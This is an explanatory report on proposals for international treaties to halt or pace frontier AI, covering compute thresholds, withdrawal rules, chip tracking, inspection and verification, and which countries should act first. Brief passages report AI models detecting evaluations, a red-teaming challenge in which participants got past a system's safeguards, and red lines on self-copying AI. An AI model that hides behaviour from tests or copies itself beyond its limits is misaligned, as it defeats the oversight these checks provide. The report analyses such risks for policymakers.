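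How much the treaty restricts therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Most models will go ahead if officials must prove danger, but if developers must prove safety, the treaty could halt development for as long as none of them can. Scholefield, Martin and Barten lean towards the stricter version, since the institutes would have to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable.

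A global compute cap is simpler, but its supporters disagree widely about where to set it. Miotti and Wasil proposed 10²¹ FLOP in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in later plans. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would require a licence above 10²⁵ and forbid training above 10²⁷. A later plan by Miotti and other colleagues sets the same two thresholds, which makes its limit a million times higher than the one he proposed in 2023. The later plan also caps computing speed at 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, a run would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give other governments time to notice an illegal run and respond.

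Governments could also set red lines that ban AI with certain abilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives as examples AI that can copy itself without help and AI that can do a large share of today's intellectual work. Such a rule would target the danger directly, and better algorithms wouldn't make it obsolete. But nobody has defined these abilities precisely enough to prevent loopholes. And since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, a developer might learn only afterwards that it had crossed a red line.

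Another design is meant to pace AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company keeps its chips and its revenue, which should make the rule easier to accept. The rule needs a definition of what counts as making AI more capable, and *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting too much over counting too little. A bigger problem is that companies keep buying chips. If a company's total computing power grew to 3.3 times its original size, 20% of it would equal the original 66%.

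### How quickly a compute limit wears out

A compute limit is only useful while it takes a lot of compute to build something dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what once took 3.6 × 10²⁵. To keep models at the same level of ability, officials would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2.8 × 10²² by then.

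The most capable models also need less compute than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any of those models, and they also fell below the 10²⁶ threshold above which the Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers to report.

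The table below shows how long it would take before a training run just under each cap could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Scher and colleagues assume threefold efficiency gains a year, half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate.

| Cap in FLOP | Proposed by | Threefold gains a year | Sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 10.5 years | 6.4 years |
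| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | No wait | No wait |

These figures assume that progress stays steady and helps small runs as much as large ones, neither of which is certain. Still, the MIRI limit would probably last for years rather than the decades a halt might need.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this and propose lowering the thresholds over time and restricting research. Lowering the thresholds works only for a while. At sixfold gains, the cap would have to drop to 10²² FLOP after about two and a half years, and 16 H100s can do that much in a week. Inspectors would then have to find very small clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s are already hard to detect. There would also be pressure to raise the thresholds.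 Epoch AI, a research group, points out that any fixed threshold covers more and more models as training gets cheaper, so regulators must either handle the growing number of models or raise the threshold.

The agreement would therefore rely mostly on the research ban. If the ban slowed efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, the 10²⁴ limit would last about eleven years instead of two and a half. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven in a single step. A different approach to AI might need so few chips that a handful of people could develop it on ordinary computers.

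The use of AI to speed up AI research may be a bigger gap in the ban. The draft mainly controls training and lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could, an agreement would also have to control what people use it for. Amodei says AI is now starting to improve itself, so a treaty signed today would probably need to supervise existing models much more closely than the MIRI draft does.

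*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. Loss falls whether a model improves through more chips or better algorithms, so a limit based on it wouldn't become less effective as algorithms improve, as a compute cap does. Pachocki has in mind limits that companies adopt themselves, but a treaty could use the same measure.

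Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model learns from rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on an index of general capability, where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and auditors stationed inside companies. That seems sensible, but it gives up the main advantage of a compute threshold, a single number that two suspicious governments can agree on.

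### When the limits should end

Most people who want to limit AI also want its benefits eventually, so an agreement has to address how the limits will end. Finke examined earlier agreements on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined a goal that would end the agreement once it was met. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

A state cannot easily leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it needs the consent of all the other parties, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It can also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw, but this exception is narrow. A government that might see AI differently in two years has good reason not to sign such a treaty. If it signed and then changed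 its mind, it would be tempted to cheat.

The agreement in the MIRI draft has no end date. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during those months it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, the remaining parties could still attack any superintelligence project it started. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls against misuse. They would also want a cautious AI project under global monitoring, but they leave the details open.

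Finke would instead have the agreement last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw early with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to build. The short notice would let a party resume work before an outsider could overtake it, whereas MIRI's 12 months would give the other parties time to make sure the departing state can't race.

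The two plans also differ in what happens if the United States and China disagree about continuing the halt. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay until both agree to loosen them, so either country can keep the halt in place. Under Finke's plan, the halt ends unless both agree to extend it, so either country can end it by refusing. A government should therefore prefer the MIRI draft if it fears AI more than being held to limits it no longer wants, and Finke's plan otherwise.

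A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safe. Companies could prepare for it and lobby against renewal. If an agreement limited compute alone, and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, they would be nearly 8,000 times as efficient after five years. The real figure would probably be lower, because the limit would restrict the large experiments researchers need to find improvements, but lifting it could still cause a sudden jump in capability.

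Conditions based on actual safety would be better in principle, but they are hard to write. Finke describes a test in which well-rewarded people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards. Nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public. If the first result had counted as proof of safety under a treaty, the limits would have been lifted too early. This is a good reason to let a specialist body write the conditions later, as long as the parties don't treat creating that body as a substitute for deciding the conditions.

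### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the drawbacks of their plan. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades, including any medical discoveries that better general-purpose systems could have made. The United States would give up its lead, AI companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose commercial or military secrets.

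The draft could also help authoritarian governments. It would concentrate computing power in a limited number of supervised sites and have states monitor researchers. Officials might interview people who used to work on restricted topics and track where they work now. A government that already persecutes scientists could use the agreement as a respectable excuse.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is only a few years away, but less so if it is decades away, because people would then live under the surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything.

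A shorter halt would have fewer drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough, because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. A longer halt would give researchers more time, but also give a secret project more time to succeed. They admit that leaders who suspected such a project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

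## Checking that states comply

A government that holds back its own AI companies needs evidence that rival governments are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task of getting this evidence into four questions. Did each declared computing job happen as described? Do the resulting models follow the rules? Do the declared jobs account for all the chips in known data centres? Are there any secret data centres?

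A state that cheats will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Even excellent checks on declared data centres therefore achieve little if the state can build a secret one.

### Tracking chips

Chips that have not been made yet are the easiest to track. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and only three companies make the specialized memory those chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, and owners could report every sale and move to a central registry. Scher and Thiergart think a registry would take less than a year to set up. The registry would miss chips that disappeared on the way to a customer and older chips that nobody reported.

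Older chips are the bigger gap in tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and can link 15.7 million of them to a company. They expect that with more work, researchers would trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Governments might do better because they can demand sales records that outside researchers never see.

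Each country would also declare its data centres and let foreign inspectors visit. The inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the registry. A sample of 60 would reveal a gap about 95% of the time if 5% of the chips at a large site were missing, but only 26% of the time if 0.5% were missing.

These visits need no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready to use now. But they take a lot of staff, and inspectors can't see what happens between visits. Cameras and guarded exits would help, and nuclear inspectors already use round-the-clock surveillance. The main obstacle is political, because a state has to let the inspectors in.

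Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and its response times would show roughly how far it was from each server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to develop. Each chip would need a secret digital key that nobody could extract, and they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government.

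### Checking what the chips do

A count of chips doesn't show whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. The crudest solution is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to do this and inspectors to keep confirming that the chips stay off. This would work today, but it would deprive people of AI services that the agreement allows.

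Compute accounting would let permitted work continue. The operator of a data centre records every job, and inspectors check that the recorded jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and its operator can prove what they did for 95% of a month. In the remaining 5%, the chips could perform about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That is almost two thirds of the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but less than a thousandth of the 10²⁷ that other plans allow. A strict limit therefore needs much more precise accounting.

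Inspectors also have to test whether the records are true. They could rerun part of a declared job at a computing facility that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Power meters can give some idea of what chips are doing, but Scher and Thiergart think a well-funded state could defeat them. The readings would be more reliable if inspectors could briefly see the code and record how much power it normally uses.

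Another option is to limit how much data passes between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and slow connections to everything else. Each group can still generate text for customers, but the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need something soon, because it requires only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. The limit might prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video, and new training methods could make it less effective.

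More secure methods would take longer. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a tamper-proof monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Developing secure new chips would take at least two years, and replacing enough of the old ones would take more than another year. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The five years would start when governments commit to the work, so every year of delay pushes back the earliest date for a well-verified agreement.

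### Finding undeclared sites

Intelligence agencies can already search for secret data centres without the other country's permission, using satellites, informants, intercepted messages and financial records. Large data centres are fairly easy to see because they need so much cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study, and it used public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they would also face governments trying to hide them.

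How much this matters depends on the compute limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed limits, assuming each H100 runs at the same speed as in the earlier estimates.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
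| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

Exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a few years would require a site large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it. But someone could exceed the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in weeks at a site too small for satellites to find. This is a good reason to track chips, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, instead of relying on a search for buildings. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search only for older chips.

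People working on a secret project might also expose it. Whistleblower programmes are simple and could start almost at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

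Nobody knows how well this would work against a small, loyal team in a country that punishes informants. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. It came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, which no treaty could have planned for.

### What three weak checks add up to

None of these methods is reliable alone, but together they might be good enough. In the invented race described earlier, a penalty of 40 points deterred cheating if the chance of detection was at least 55%. Suppose that inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project in time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 66%, which is above the 55% needed.

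That multiplication assumes the checks are independent, so that if one fails, the others are no more likely to fail. But a project that hides well from satellites may also choose its staff carefully. Suppose half of all secret projects are so well protected that no check can find them, and each check has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. Each check still finds 30% of projects overall, but the three together now find only 47%. That is below 55%, so a state can expect to gain from cheating.

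Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can both fail if everyone involved keeps a violation secret, so an agreement that already has a whistleblower programme would probably gain more from adding the recording devices than from adding interviews.

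The checks must also cover the same violation. If all three apply only to declared data centres, their combined 66% chance of detection does not apply to a secret one.

More checks also bring more false alarms. If each of three independent checks raises a false alarm about an honest state in 5% of years, at least one will do so in about 14% of years. A direct channel, like the planned American–Chinese hotline for AI incidents, might help officials clear up a false alarm. Otherwise the accused state may have to open a sensitive site to prove its innocence.

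### Why honest states resist inspection

Arms races are expensive, and agreements to limit them could leave both sides better off, yet states seldom make them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the risks of inspection. A state could remove the other side's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would also learn things that could help their own country in a war.

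In their model, one state might arm secretly while another monitors it. If we ignore the lower value of future gains, the monitored state has no reason to cheat in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from successful arming, and k is its cost. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, because the other state finds out either through monitoring or when the new weapons appear.

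With invented values of S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 10%, monitoring must detect at least 33% of attempts at secret arming. If these attempts become twice as likely to succeed (λ = 20%), the required detection rate rises to 88%. A technology that lets a cheater get ahead quickly, as AI might, therefore needs much closer monitoring.

But inspections can also reveal too much. If the other state learns enough about the monitored state, it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing that much. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

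Iraq is a clear example of how a state can have good reason to obstruct inspectors even when it has no active weapons programme to hide. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam. The United States therefore couldn't confirm that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

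How serious this problem is for AI depends on what else inspectors would find in a data centre, which might include model weights, training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work. An inspector who stole a leading model's weights could hand a rival much of what it was racing to build. But many data centres belong to ordinary companies, so inspecting them is less threatening than inspecting a military base. To limit what inspections could expose, Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment.

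Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a closed state than for one with a free press, because more of what inspectors see there is secret. That suggests China would have more to fear than the United States, although American companies have the more advanced models to lose.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

Engineers hope to prove that a computation followed the rules without showing the other side the model or its data. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

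1. Equipment in the data centre turns a record of each computation into a short code, known as a cryptographic commitment. The code doesn't reveal the data, but the owner can't later present different data without the mismatch showing.
2. When inspectors want to check a computation, the owner sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test whether the computation broke any rules and report only the result.

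Some advanced chips already have security features that could produce such codes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on the chips. A device at a data centre's connection to the outside world would record a code and a time for all traffic in and out. The owner would later have to show that the declared jobs match that traffic.

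Both designs still require the two countries to trust some equipment. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a hidden flaw in the neutral data centre could leak the information it was meant to protect. Harack and colleagues suggest making the recording devices from older, simpler chips, which the two countries could produce together. That may work for the recorders, but the neutral data centre needs enough computing power to repeat or test large AI jobs, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

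### Checking limits on research

Research is harder to check than training because it can need very little hardware. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Inspectors would have some advantages, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Few people can advance the best models, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort on such research to 1–10% of its former level, since most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

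Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures. Known AI companies could have permanent auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had resident government inspectors since 1978. AI programs could scan the companies' code and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had skipped or fooled the scan. For secret projects, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would probably work best, supported by international search warrants. A legal right to inspect may not help much if governments are reluctant to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any site in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no government has ever requested one.

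Inspectors could also review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Good chip monitoring would reduce the harm from undetected research, because a group that secretly discovered a better algorithm couldn't use it on monitored chips without risking exposure. Tests of finished models could also help, since an unexplained improvement would suggest that someone was breaking the rules. However, these tests are becoming less reliable because models are increasingly able to detect them.

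Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI research makes it worse. Today, a secret project needs human experts who might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project may need only chips and a few people to run them. Whistleblowers and interviews would then be much less useful, and the agreement would depend even more on tracking chips. Scher expects AI to be doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

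### Whether anyone could verify China's compliance

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, thinks nobody could check China's promises about AI. On Fox News in September 2026, he contrasted them with Soviet promises about nuclear weapons. According to the Associated Press, he said that slowing down without verification would "hand the whole ball game to China".

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) makes a similar argument in more detail. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and found that arms control is hardest when a technology looks the same in civilian and military use and is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look so closely to detect a violation that they also learn many other secrets. States failed to control almost every technology of this kind, including anti-satellite weapons. Nuclear technology also looks similar in civilian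 and military use, but it has few other uses, so inspections reveal less. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems and call the challenges of controlling it "insurmountable".

This argument is strongest against limits on military AI. A cap on all large training runs doesn't require inspectors to tell a military model from a civilian one, because the cap applies to both, though the secrecy problem would remain. Harack and colleagues similarly expect rules on AI weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work, but they are much more optimistic about rules for data centres.

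Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they build. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late if the damage was a permanent loss of control.

Others accept that verification will never be perfect. Wagman, who was not answering Sacks by name, proposes that governments agree on warning signs, such as a sudden jump in a developer's use of computing power, that would trigger a slowdown before anyone built a dangerous system. Washington would still need a way to detect those signs inside Chinese companies. CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China* reported that Khanna, a California Democrat, called for data-centre checks that could distinguish training from other uses. Such checks are possible in principle, but measuring power use alone would not be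 enough.

Countries that distrust each other can still agree to close inspection. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, led by the START I nuclear treaty with 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a large scale, scored only 19. Miars and colleagues think the two superpowers accepted strict checks because each had the power and the motive to demand them from the other. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted different kinds of checks, and don't measure how often those checks caught cheating. Miars and colleagues also expect inspectors to have more trouble getting deep access to AI systems than to weapons.

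China also has doubts. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies. China would therefore probably accept American inspectors only if the United States accepted Chinese ones, and Washington would have to decide what it was willing to show them.

American satellites can already look for very large data centres in China without its permission. With China's cooperation, inspectors could soon start counting chips and visiting declared sites, and they could confirm that chips were switched off. Sacks is therefore wrong if he means that nothing could be checked, though he is largely right about the present if he means detailed checks on what Chinese data centres compute.

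These tools would be most useful for enforcing a high limit such as 10²⁷ FLOP, since breaking it takes a huge number of chips. But a limit that high would allow most of Anthropic's recent models. To enforce a limit low enough to stop them, governments would have to find much smaller sites and account for chip use much more precisely than they can today.

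## Who must join and what keeps them in

A slowdown has to bind every country that could build dangerous AI, and for now there are few. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A somewhat different group, which includes Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, controls the supply of chips. So the Dutch government matters to an agreement even though no Dutch company leads in AI.

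These governments are unlikely to all move at once, and people who want an agreement disagree about who should go first.

### Washington and Beijing first

Scher and colleagues would start with the two countries that hold 90% of the computing power. They don't think a deal between those two alone would be enough, since the next country could reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. But they expect nearly everyone else to follow. In a post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI explains that most such countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. If China, the United States and its close allies all joined, outsiders would find it almost impossible to make up-to-date AI chips.

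This order requires two rivals to agree before anyone else has put pressure on them. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI assessed the risks of AI for the US government in 2024, doubt that the two will agree by treaty. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to approve it. The brothers expect a disaster to change minds. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die, after which Trump negotiates directly with Xi. They want the means of enforcement ready before then. A deal made that quickly could rely only on checks that already work, such as confirming that chips are switched off.

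Some of the preparation could start now. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the existing talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapidly improving AI and to prepare verification.

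### Democracies first

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company lets outside experts work inside it with access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI. Governments help where the law gets in the way.
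3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has begun the first step, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same. For the third step, The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves might come later.

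The plan relies on the American advantage in chips. Anthropic regards Chinese researchers as world-class but thinks a shortage of computing power holds them back. Amodei argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. Yet he also warns that a destructive swarm of AI agents could arrive within six to twelve months. Negotiations that waited for the wider lead could therefore come too late, and the first two steps and the narrow deals would have to contain the danger in the meantime.

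*America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that coordination among American companies alone could slow frontier AI development worldwide if foreign developers rely heavily on copying what American models can do. The essay presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models. If the dependence is high, the United States could slow down and keep its lead.

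Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts the first step. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would depend on that company for access, and if they were paid far less than its employees, many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its collapse. China would have even less reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company. The evaluators' reports could support an international agreement only if China could pick some of the evaluators or check their work.

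The Toda Peace Institute objects to the group being closed, because an engineered disease would spread to members and non-members alike, and because an arrangement that leaves out much of the world will struggle to verify compliance or seem legitimate. This is a serious problem if the group expects outsiders to accept rules they didn't help write, but less serious if members apply the rules only to their own companies.

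### Middle powers first

A third approach starts with countries such as France, India, Japan and Canada, which can't easily win a race to superintelligence but would suffer if someone lost control of it or used it to dominate them. They could form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China, then press both to accept limits.

Under one detailed plan, such a coalition would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would just about qualify. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from stricter export controls to sanctions, then to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a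 right of self-defence.

The planners hope that as countries join, others will follow, since each new member increases the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually either superpower could isolate the other by joining. This would have to happen early, because a government that thinks superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous losses for a chance at total victory.

The coalition's best leverage is the chip supply chain, which depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. But the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and Washington could press them one at a time. It could also offer rewards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the US government to treat partners such as India more generously and to use chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. A government that receives scarce chips on good terms has a reason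 to stay out of a coalition against the supplier. The coalition could punish members who defect, but the punishment would have to outweigh what Washington offers.

Forethought, a research organization, has a less confrontational plan. It advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI, because catching up would be very hard. Instead, they should secure access to American models and build things that powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors. Those with nuclear weapons should make sure those weapons could survive a first strike. The plan would preserve some bargaining power but do little to slow the race. The Institute for Progress suggests that countries with national AI institutes develop verification technology together. They could do so without the superpowers' permission, and it would make a later deal between the superpowers easier.

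### What would keep members in

Promising governments a share of the benefits could help keep them in an agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a state would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The United States and China could therefore agree in advance that whoever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains.

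A hypothetical example shows how much room there might be for such a deal. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China has 20%, and each values its share of the prize by the square root, so the first quarter is worth as much as the other three quarters combined. China's gamble is then worth 0.2, while a guaranteed 20% share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45. China would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, and the United States any above 64%, so both are better off with any split that gives the United States between 64% and 96%.

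Overconfidence can leave no room for a deal. If China believed it had a 70% chance of winning, it would demand at least a 49% share, and no split could satisfy both sides. A close race in which each side expects to win is therefore a bad time to bargain over shares.

Even a good agreement to share could fail once one side wins the race, because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, the winner would have no incentive to honour it. Each side would therefore want some power over the other's machines. Forethought mentions putting American data centres where other countries could easily attack them, such as in space. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. But a hacker or a hostile government could misuse such a switch, so each side would accept the arrangement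 only if it considered that vulnerability less dangerous than an unrestrained rival.

Nobody wins the race during a halt, so members don't have to divide a winner's gains. The rewards for joining are more modest. Under MIRI's proposal, members would get access to shared computing clusters for useful AI applications, with technical help and lower costs for poorer countries. The major economies would pay for most of the early monitoring, when costs are highest. These benefits might attract a country with few chips. They matter little to the United States, which has plenty, so its main reason to stay would be that China was also holding back.

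Violations need a quick response. In the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The Executive Council may then order an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

But the United States and China each have a veto on the Council, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or sanctions against itself. The formal procedure therefore works best against smaller states. Against a superpower, the draft relies on Article XII, which lets any member act on credible evidence and has the Council review the action afterwards. The middle-power plan tries to make penalties more dependable by listing them in advance for each violation. All members would impose them together, so the offender couldn't easily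 single out one member for retaliation.

Rules on withdrawal face a similar difficulty. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to disable its large chip clusters, a demand they say goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A state that leaves in order to race would be unlikely to disable the chips it needs, but its refusal would reveal its plans and give the other members time to respond. Time alone may not be enough, as North Korea showed when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

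### Countries that stay outside

A country could refuse to join and take advantage of other countries' restraint. Its companies could sell more capable AI, and researchers might move there to continue work that members had banned. Members could also run secret projects there.

MIRI mainly proposes denying outsiders advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Old chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink over time. Members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services so that careless foreign companies couldn't undercut domestic ones. They would also make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world, and would pay former AI developers to work on safer topics. An international centre did something similar from 1994, when it began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that other governments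 wouldn't hire them.

How well chip controls work depends on the limit on training compute. To enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, they would have to let almost no chips through, because about 1,000 H100s could exceed it in weeks.

As a last resort, the MIRI draft would let members attack illegal projects in countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Members can promise not to retaliate if another member attacks them under the treaty, but they can't make that promise for a country outside it. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed how far it allows a state to strike first. Attacking a data centre because of what someone might train there would stretch the rule considerably.

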